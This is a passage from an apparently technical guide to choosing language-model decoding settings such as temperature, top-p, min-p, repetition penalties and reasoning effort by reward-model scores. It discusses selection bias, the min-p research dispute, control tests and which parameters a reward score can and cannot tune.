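Scoring the winner on held-out prompts removes the inflation. The winner ranked first partly because errors on the selection prompts happened to raise its score. Its errors on new prompts had no influence on the choice, so they average zero. In the example, the winner's expected lead would fall from 0.08 on the selection prompts to zero on held-out prompts.

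Hu and Tang measured the effect in loops where Qwen models rewrote their own instructions and kept any version that scored better on a small test set. With 16 test questions, the final score on that set was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Comparing 12 settings once should inflate scores less, because the loops repeatedly selected versions using the same questions.

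A held-out result is still noisy. In the same experiments, using 64 fresh questions removed the average bias, but individual estimates of improvement were off by about 6 points. If a developer tests several settings on the held-out prompts and keeps the best, those prompts no longer give an unbiased estimate, because they were used for selection.

Held-out prompts don't help if the reward model is wrong. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case, unrelated to language models, in which a prediction model passes the usual checks, including evaluation on separate data, yet the option it ranks best is worthless. Similarly, a reward model biased toward length will overrate a setting that produces longer responses, even on new prompts.

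### The dispute over min-p

Research on min-p, which keeps every token whose probability is above a given fraction of the top token's, shows how these problems can affect published results. Nguyen and colleagues reported that min-p improved both the quality and the diversity of text, especially at high temperatures. Their evidence included mathematics and science benchmarks, an AI judge and human ratings. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, selected the paper for an oral presentation in 2025.

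Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the data and concluded that min-p was no better than older methods. In the human study, participants had rated stories sampled with min-p, with top-p and with temperature alone, but the original paper left out the ratings for temperature alone, a third of the total. It also pooled the remaining ratings into a single test, including those for top-p at 0.1, a very restrictive value that gave nearly identical stories and lowered top-p's average.

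Schaeffer and colleagues ran 12 paired tests comparing min-p with both alternatives on quality and diversity at three temperatures. Five favoured min-p at the 5% significance level. But with 12 tests, chance alone will often produce a significant result. Only one result remained significant after a Bonferroni correction, which allows for this by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests.

Min-p had the higher average in all 12 comparisons, which hints at a small advantage, but the study can't show whether it is real. Every participant read the same three stories for each setting, all written from one prompt. The tests therefore account for differences between readers, but not for how much the stories would differ if the model wrote new ones. Ratings from 54 readers can be precise for those three stories and still provide little evidence about the setting that produced them.

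The other main criticism was that min-p had more chances to win, because Nguyen and colleagues tried about twice as many settings for it as for top-p in the AI-judge experiment, and about ten times as many as for temperature alone. Each measured win rate in that experiment had a standard error of 1.9 points. With that much noise, the best of 20 settings for one method would beat the best of 2 for an equally good method by about 2.5 points on average.

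Luck appears to have inflated the highest win rate in the published results. The top setting, min-p 0.1 at temperature 1.5, won 56.5% of comparisons with ordinary sampling, but only 52.9% in a second row that appears to be the same setting with a different random seed. About 30 settings in the table had similar win rates. If they were equally good and their errors were independent, luck would put the highest win rate nearly 4 points above its true value, which is about the size of this drop.

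Schaeffer and colleagues tested four sampling methods on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, with nine models in two versions each. They used 31 temperatures and six values of each truncation parameter. To make the comparison fair, they drew the same number of settings at random for each method, recorded the best score, and repeated this 150 times. Schaeffer (2025) reported in a blog post that the method made little difference for 15 of the 18 model versions and that top-p did better for the other three. A rerun with a more suitable prompt format gave nearly the same results, except that min-p did better on two Gemma models.

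Nguyen and colleagues don't seem to have published a point-by-point reply, but they revised their paper to add the missing ratings, withdrew a claim about how many software projects used min-p, and ran a second human study. In the first study, the software had applied temperature after truncation, which weakens the effect of truncation. The second study applied temperature first and found much larger differences. At temperature 3.0, stories sampled with min-p 0.1 scored 5.8 out of 10 for quality, and those sampled with top-p 0.9 scored 1.2. They also defend comparing methods at fixed temperatures, arguing that users often choose a temperature first, and cite independent tests that broadly agreed with their results. In one of their mathematics experiments, they tested 20 settings each for min-p and top-p, and min-p had the better balance of accuracy and diversity.

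Schaeffer and colleagues answered that min-p's large advantages occur where every method does worse than it would at temperature 1.0. The revised paper reports a diversity score of 7.8 for min-p 0.05 at temperature 2.0, the highest in the second study, but Schaeffer and colleagues calculated 5.8 from the public data. If 7.8 is right, raising the temperature with min-p increases diversity but somewhat reduces quality, whereas 5.8 would mean that it reduces both. The November 2025 revision still reports 7.8.

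*Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy* (Schaeffer, 2026) makes a similar complaint about p-less sampling, a newer method with no parameter to tune. On one GSM8K measure, p-less sampling scored 0.267 and top-p with a tuned cutoff scored 0.264. This is one side's account, and conferences have repeatedly rejected the min-p critique.

Min-p clearly keeps text coherent at temperatures where top-p fails. At ordinary temperatures, the evidence doesn't show that it is better than a well-tuned alternative. A developer comparing truncation rules should try the same number of settings for each and retest the best ones on new prompts.

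### Controls that expose a useless score

Comparing the reward model's choice with a random choice takes little extra work and can show whether a ranking contains any information. Lambert suggests this in *Rejection Sampling*, a chapter of the textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, for a related method that trains a language model on its highest-scoring responses. The chapter's example code also trains a version on randomly chosen responses. If the version trained on the highest-scoring responses does no better, the reward model or the sampled responses provide no useful signal on those prompts.

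To test the setting that the reward model scored highest, a developer can draw a random decoding setting from the list for each prompt and have people compare its response with the winner's. The reward model can't be the judge, because the developer used its scores to choose the winner. With 200 prompts, the winner needs a win rate of about 57% to be clearly better than a random choice. This test is easy to pass if the list includes some terrible settings, so the developer should also compare the winner with the default.

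To check whether the winning setting's lead could be luck without involving people, the developer can shuffle the setting labels within each prompt, recalculate the averages and record the winner's lead. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how often chance produces a lead as large as the real one. This test automatically accounts for the number of settings, but it can show only that the reward model consistently prefers one setting, and that preference may still be a bias. A second reward model can reveal the bias if it doesn't have the same one.

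A developer can check the noise estimate by running the default setting twice with different seeds. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar null test, comparing two samples from the same model, where no true difference exists. With the variances assumed above and 500 prompts with four responses per prompt, the two averages should differ by less than 0.08 about 95% of the time. A much larger difference suggests a fault, such as responses that share random draws. Because both runs use the same prompts, this check doesn't test whether a result would hold on other prompts.

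A setting known to be bad, such as temperature 2.0 with no truncation, can serve as a control. If the reward model doesn't clearly rank it last, there is no reason to trust its ranking of the sensible settings.

### A procedure for a small team

The following plan compares six alternatives with the default. It assumes that per-prompt differences have a standard deviation of about 1.2, which the team should check with a small trial.

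1. Decide on the smallest gap worth acting on, for example 0.1 points.
2. Collect about 1,600 prompts that resemble real requests. Set 1,100 aside as held-out prompts, enough to detect a gap of 0.1 about 80% of the time.
3. On the other 500, generate four responses per prompt under each of the seven settings. Run the default a second time with new seeds, and add one deliberately bad setting. This makes 18,000 responses.
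4. Score everything with one reward model. If the two default runs differ too much or the bad setting does well, find out why before continuing.
5. Subtract the default's average from each alternative's on every prompt, then calculate the mean difference and its standard error. Pick the leader.
6. Generate four responses per held-out prompt under the leader and the default, another 8,800 in all. Score them with the original reward model and a second one.
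7. Have people compare a sample of the two settings' responses without knowing which is which, and run the safety test described earlier.
8. Switch if the leader passes the safety test, its 95% range on the held-out prompts lies entirely above zero, and neither the second reward model nor the readers favour the default.

The plan tests only one setting on the held-out prompts, so the final comparison needs no correction for the number of settings tried. Ranking all seven would require one. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) argues that comparisons among several models or parameter values need both pairing and a correction for multiple comparisons. With six alternatives to the default, the Bonferroni correction raises the required lead from 1.96 to about 2.64 standard errors.

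If the range includes zero, the team should usually keep the default, because the model's developer has usually tested it and a random alternative is probably worse. Adopting whichever setting scored higher would be reasonable if the alternatives were as likely to be better as worse. Hu and Tang show that when the alternatives are probably worse, the best rule for a single decision is to switch only if the alternative leads by some minimum amount, which grows with the measurement error and with how bad the alternatives are on average. Over whole runs of their loops, the stricter rules they tried did no better than accepting every apparent improvement, so the exact threshold may matter less than using a fresh set of prompts.

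Keeping the default after a careful test sacrifices little quality. With 1,100 held-out prompts the margin is about 0.07, so a setting that scores 0.03 above the default is probably no more than 0.10 points better. At a gap of 0.10, the reward model predicts that people would prefer that setting's response to the default's about 52% of the time.

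## Which parameters a reward score can tune and which it cannot

A reward model that scores one response at a time can tune only what shows in a single response. More prompts or a more accurate reward model won't change this. For a prompt *x*, a setting's average score is

$$\bar r(x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, r(x, y)$$

where *p(y | x)* is the probability that the setting produces response *y*, and *r(x, y)* is the score of that response. An average can't exceed the highest score that goes into it, so the ideal setting by this measure would return the top-scoring response every time. The formula has no term for how the responses differ from one another, what they cost, or what happens after someone acts on them.

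### Temperature and top-p

A reward score can usually tune temperature and top-p for single replies, because both affect the wording, accuracy and coherence of each reply. How much this helps depends on the task. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared greedy decoding with sampling at temperature 1.0 and no truncation. The sampling figures below are averages over 16 to 128 runs.

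| Benchmark | Llama 3 8B, greedy | Llama 3 8B, sampling | GPT-4 Turbo, greedy | GPT-4 Turbo, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (everyday requests) | 26.8 | 29.2 | 49.6 | 50.1 |
| Arena-Hard (mostly technical requests) | 23.5 | 18.4 | 80.1 | 75.2 |
| MMLU-Redux (multiple choice) | 47.8 | 50.7 | 82.6 | 82.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 67.6 | 64.4 | 84.5 | 83.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 58.5 | 31.8 | 89.6 | 84.1 |

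Sampling hurt programming most. When reward models picked the best of up to 128 programs that Llama 3 sampled for each problem, the picks solved 60 to 62% of the problems, hardly more than a single greedy attempt. At temperature 1.5, Llama 3 struggled to solve the mathematics and programming problems at all, yet it did fairly well on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where another language model judges the answers. A developer who tuned temperature only on judged chat replies could therefore choose a setting at which the model writes poor code.

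These models are old, and greedy decoding can be a bad choice for newer ones that reason at length before answering. When Roush and colleagues tested six such models on competition mathematics, the models got 30.6% right with greedy decoding and 42.4% with temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. At least half of the greedy attempts ended in a loop.

Changing the temperature within the usual range often has little effect on how well recent models perform. In *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), GPT 5.4 checked engineering requirements for faults, and its median accuracy rose only from 0.64 at temperature 0 to 0.66 at 1.0. *Artificial Phantasia* (2025) found no significant difference between temperatures of 0.1, 0.55 and 1.0 when Gemini 3 Pro solved puzzles that people solve by picturing shapes. *Spicing up Genetic Netlist Generation with LLMs* (Uhlich, Gençer and colleagues, 2026) used a circuit simulator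 to score electronic circuits proposed by a language model. Temperature 0.7 with top-p 0.9 had the best median, but the other settings came close, and the wording of the prompt mattered more. A faulty reward model can't explain the small differences between settings in that study, because the scores came from a simulator.

Temperature affected the scores of *Writer-R1*, the writing model from the first section, more than top-p did. The scores came from a 7-billion-parameter critic trained to grade writing. Four experts also graded the model's writing, but only to compare it with other models, so their grades don't show whether readers would prefer the temperature that the critic scored highest.

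The invented scores below show how varying one parameter at a time, as the developers of *Writer-R1* did, can miss the best pair.

| Temperature | Top-p 0.8 | Top-p 0.9 | Top-p 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 1.15 | 1.08 | 0.90 |
| 1.3 | 1.05 | 0.85 | 0.40 |

Suppose a developer sets top-p to 1.0 and tries the three temperatures. Temperature 0.7 gets the highest score, 1.00. The developer then keeps that temperature and tries the other values of top-p, and the best is 0.9, which scores 1.03. The developer never tests the best pair, temperature 1.0 with top-p 0.8, which scores 1.15. Temperature 1.0 scored lower in the first step only because top-p at 1.0 doesn't remove any unlikely tokens.

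Roush and colleagues measured this kind of interaction with min-p on eight models. The quality of long texts collapsed above temperature 1.3 with min-p at 0.02, and above 1.6 with min-p at 0.1. With min-p at 0.3, it held up reasonably well even at temperature 2.5. A temperature sweep with min-p at 0.02 would therefore rule out temperatures that work with min-p at 0.3.

Truncating before applying temperature weakens the interaction between the two. On long structured outputs such as tables, doing so raised the score for two Qwen models from 1% to 25% at top-p 0.95 and temperature 1.5. Most software applies temperature first, so testing pairs of temperature and truncation values is safer.

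### Repetition penalties and length limits

Song and colleagues also tried repetition penalties from 0.8 to 1.2 on Llama 3 8B. The default of 1.0 applies no penalty, and lower values encourage repetition. The default was usually best, though AlpacaEval results were slightly better at 1.2. On GSM8K the best value was 0.9, and accuracy fell as the penalty rose, probably because a solution has to repeat numbers from the question.

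Answer length could explain a gain like the one on AlpacaEval, so it needs checking. Song and colleagues suggested that the judge preferred shorter answers, but they compared lengths between greedy decoding and sampling, not between penalties. If they are right, the penalty helped only by shortening answers, and asking the model to be brief would do the same with less risk. Temperature can also change length. Llama 3's solutions to the GSM8K problems were 45% longer with sampling than with greedy decoding.

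Penalties can also damage code and names. Suppose a program has already used a variable called `total`, and the model needs it again. The right token has a raw score of 20, and a wrong token that hasn't appeared yet has 18. At temperature 1, the right token is 7.4 times as likely as the wrong one. A repetition penalty of 1.2 lowers the right token's score to 16.7, which makes the wrong token 3.8 times as likely as the right one. The same can happen to a surname in a letter. One wrong word in a long response may barely lower the reward, so a developer should also run the code and compare names and numbers with those in the prompt.

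Counting repeated phrases isn't enough to choose a penalty either. Roush and colleagues tested DRY, a penalty on tokens that would continue a sequence already in the text, by forcing models to write 16,000 tokens. At temperature 1, DRY cut the share of texts that ended in a loop from at least 95% to between 27 and 38%, but an AI judge's quality ratings changed by no more than 0.2 points out of 10. A quality score is therefore useful for detecting when a penalty makes text more varied but no better.

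The length limit is easier to set and doesn't need a reward model. It stops a response without changing any token's probability, so a developer can generate responses once with a generous limit, cut them short to test lower limits, and compare the share of responses that each limit cuts off. Reward scores are a risky guide here because the Open-Assistant samples included an unfinished answer that outscored two complete ones.

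### Variety across responses

Suppose a request for a story is run ten times under each of two settings. Setting A produces ten different stories, which score between 0.6 and 1.0 and average 0.8. Setting B produces the same story every time, and it scores 0.8. The two settings tie on average score, and B would win if its story scored 0.81. Someone who asks for one story wouldn't notice the repetition, but a teacher who wants a different story for each of ten pupils would find B useless.

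Variety also matters when tastes differ. Suppose half of all readers like only ornate stories, the other half like only plain ones, and the reward model scores both kinds equally. A setting that always produces ornate stories then gets the same average score as one that produces each kind half the time. But the first never satisfies half the readers, however often they ask again, while the second gives every reader a 75% chance of a story they like within two tries.

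A developer who cares about variety has to compare responses with one another. One common measure is

$$V = 1 - \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{sim}(y_i, y_j)$$

where *n* is the number of responses to a prompt and *sim* is a similarity between 0 and 1, usually calculated by a network that turns texts into lists of numbers. If the stories under setting A had an average similarity of 0.6, *V* would be 0.4 for A and 0 for B. Nonsense also raises *V*, so the calculation should include only responses of acceptable quality.

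Raising the temperature to get more variety can have only a modest effect on stories. *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 2-Chat 70B on the prompt "Write a story." at seven temperatures from nearly 0 to 2. Thirty-six people rated the stories on five-point scales. Each full point of temperature raised novelty by about 0.3 and made stories harder to follow by about 0.24. Both effects were statistically significant but small, and the experiment covered one model, one prompt and 31 stories. The raters judged novelty by comparing each story with the model's greedy story, which a reward model can't do if it scores each story alone.

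More recent models also produce similar responses. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9. In 79% of cases, one model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. With min-p at 0.1 and temperature 2.0, that share fell to 61%. Responses from different models also resembled one another, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82.

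Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the original comparison was too easy because it set these figures against responses to unrelated prompts, which had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2. Two different slogans for the same phone case will still resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe. Some extra similarity remained under a stricter comparison, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the effect is real. Jiang and colleagues' paper now describes the unrelated responses only as a reference for the scale.

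The dispute matters less for ranking settings, because both settings answer the same prompts, so any similarity that comes from the topic affects both. The drop from 79% to 61% therefore suggests that decoding can add variety, though some of the drop may come from odder text at temperature 2.0. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably increased diversity, so a developer should try that before accepting a temperature that harms quality.

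Reward models have trouble with open-ended requests even when scoring single responses. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 responses and compared the average ratings with the scores of six leading reward models. The correlation was noticeably lower among responses of similar quality and among those that divided the raters. Some of this drop is inevitable, because when true quality hardly varies, noise accounts for more of the difference between ratings. The drop still matters, because a developer choosing between two good temperatures for stories is comparing responses of similar quality.

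### Hidden errors, confidence and long tasks

Reward models learn from people's choices, so a factual error that readers rarely notice will rarely lower the score. Song and colleagues had Llama 3 8B answer each MMLU question up to 32 times and used two reward models to pick the best answer. The picks were right 63 to 64% of the time, compared with 51% for an average response. For 90% of the questions, at least one sampled answer was right. Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions inflate that figure, but the reward models clearly left many errors in place. If factual accuracy matters, a developer needs questions with known answers or people to check the claims.

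Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, can only be judged over many answers. Suppose that on a certain kind of question a model gives answer A a probability of 70% and answer B 30%, and that these match how often each is right. At temperature 1, repeated sampling gives A 70% of the time, so an answer's frequency is a good guide to how far to trust it. At temperature 0.5, A appears 84% of the time, and under greedy decoding it always appears. Yet accuracy on a single attempt rises from 58% at temperature 1 to 64% at 0.5 and 70% under greedy decoding. Even a reward model that scored correctness perfectly would therefore favour greedy decoding, where repeated answers reveal nothing about the model's uncertainty.

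Long agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools, can fail because of mistakes too rare to change an average score much. If 1% of steps contain a fatal mistake, a 200-step task succeeds 13% of the time, compared with 82% if 0.1% of steps do. If the reward model deducted 3 points per mistake, the average score per step would differ by only 0.027 points between the two cases.

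Roush and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B as a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems where a fix counts only if it passes the project's tests. The agent could take up to 500 steps. At temperature 1.0, it solved between 46 and 56% of 50 problems with each of six truncation settings, with no significant differences. At 1.5, it solved none with top-p 0.9, 48% with min-p, and 52% with top-nσ, which keeps tokens whose raw scores lie within a set number of standard deviations of the highest. In a larger set of runs at 1.5, the average number of commands per task that the software couldn't read was 6.6 with top-p and 0.08 with top-nσ.

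A decoding change that improves stories can make an agent perform worse. Roush and colleagues modified top-nσ to always keep at least two tokens. At temperature 2.0, this nearly eliminated loops in long fiction without lowering its judged quality. For coding agents, it raised the number of malformed commands per task from 0.06 to 9.6, and the share of problems solved fell to 22%. Gemma-4-31B was less sensitive, solving about half of its problems at temperature 1.5 under every truncation rule. The only safe way to choose a setting for an agent is to run complete tasks and count how many succeed.

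### Reasoning effort

Many recent models have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much they work through a problem before answering. Like temperature, it is an inference setting that changes the output without retraining the model, and some closed models let users adjust it but not temperature. A reward score can show whether more effort improves the final answer, but not whether the improvement is worth the extra money and time.

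The following example uses invented scores, a price of $10 per million tokens and a speed of 100 tokens per second.

| Effort | Average reward | Tokens per request | Cost per 1,000 requests | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.00 | 300 | $3 | 3 seconds |
| Medium | 1.10 | 1,500 | $15 | 15 seconds |
| High | 1.13 | 6,000 | $60 | 60 seconds |

High effort has the highest reward score, but it leads medium by only 0.03 points and costs four times as much. With a lead that small, we would expect people to prefer its answer only about 51% of the time. Low effort may be the best choice for a chat assistant. High effort may be worth the price for a difficult proof, but a developer should then measure how many proofs are correct.

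A sensible procedure is to set a maximum cost and delay first, and then compare rewards among the effort settings that meet both. The developer should also choose the length limit together with the effort setting. If the limit counts reasoning tokens, a high-effort response can reach it before the answer begins, and would then score low because of the limit.

### One setting for a mixture of tasks

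A setting chosen on a mixture of tasks can be wrong for every task in it, as might happen if half of the prompts asked for code and half for stories.

| Temperature | Code | Stories | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.05 |
| 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.65 |

Temperature 0.7 has the best average, though 0.2 is better for code and 1.1 is better for stories. The average favors 0.7 as long as code makes up between about 21% and 71% of the prompts. With more code, 0.2 has the best average, and with less, 1.1 does, so changing the mix of prompts is enough to change the ranking.

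Song and colleagues found a similar effect. Llama 3 8B did better with sampling on AlpacaEval and with greedy decoding on Arena-Hard, although both benchmarks test models on general requests. Song and colleagues point out that half of AlpacaEval's prompts are requests for information, while more than half of Arena-Hard's concern code. Arena-Hard's prompts are also harder, which may explain part of the difference.

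On WildBench, a benchmark of requests from real users, Llama 3 8B scored higher overall with greedy decoding than with sampling (29.6 against 26.2). The gap was wider on coding tasks (24.1 against 16.0), but the scores were almost equal on creative tasks (42.2 against 42.4). A developer who relied on the overall score would use greedy decoding for stories too, where it doesn't raise the score and removes all variety. Qwen2-7B, however, scored higher with greedy decoding even on creative tasks (39.6 against 31.4), so the best decoding method for each task depends on the model.

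Tasks whose scores vary widely between settings also affect the average more than their share of the prompts would suggest. If a bad temperature lowers the score by 1.3 points on code and 0.3 points on stories, code will usually determine which temperature has the best average. A developer should therefore check the scores for each kind of task before the average, and use separate settings if the software can tell the tasks apart. If it can't, the developer should choose a single setting that keeps every important task at or above a minimum score.

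### Parameter by parameter

| Parameter or goal | Can a reward score tune it? | What to measure as well |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature and top-p for single replies | Usually, though the gains are often small | Pairs of values, response length, scores for each task |
| Repetition, frequency and presence penalties | Partly | Length, working code, correct names and numbers |
| Length limit | No | Share of responses cut off |
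| Variety across responses | No | Similarity among acceptable responses to the same prompt |
| Factual accuracy | Only where readers notice the errors | Questions with known answers, checked claims |
| Calibration | No | Accuracy at each level of confidence |
| Any setting for long agent tasks | No, except to reject very bad settings | Complete tasks that succeed |
| Reasoning effort | Only the quality of the answer | Cost and delay |
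| Number of samples in best-of-N | Not with the reward model that picks the response | Ratings from an independent judge |
| Safety | No | Rates of harmful responses and needless refusals |
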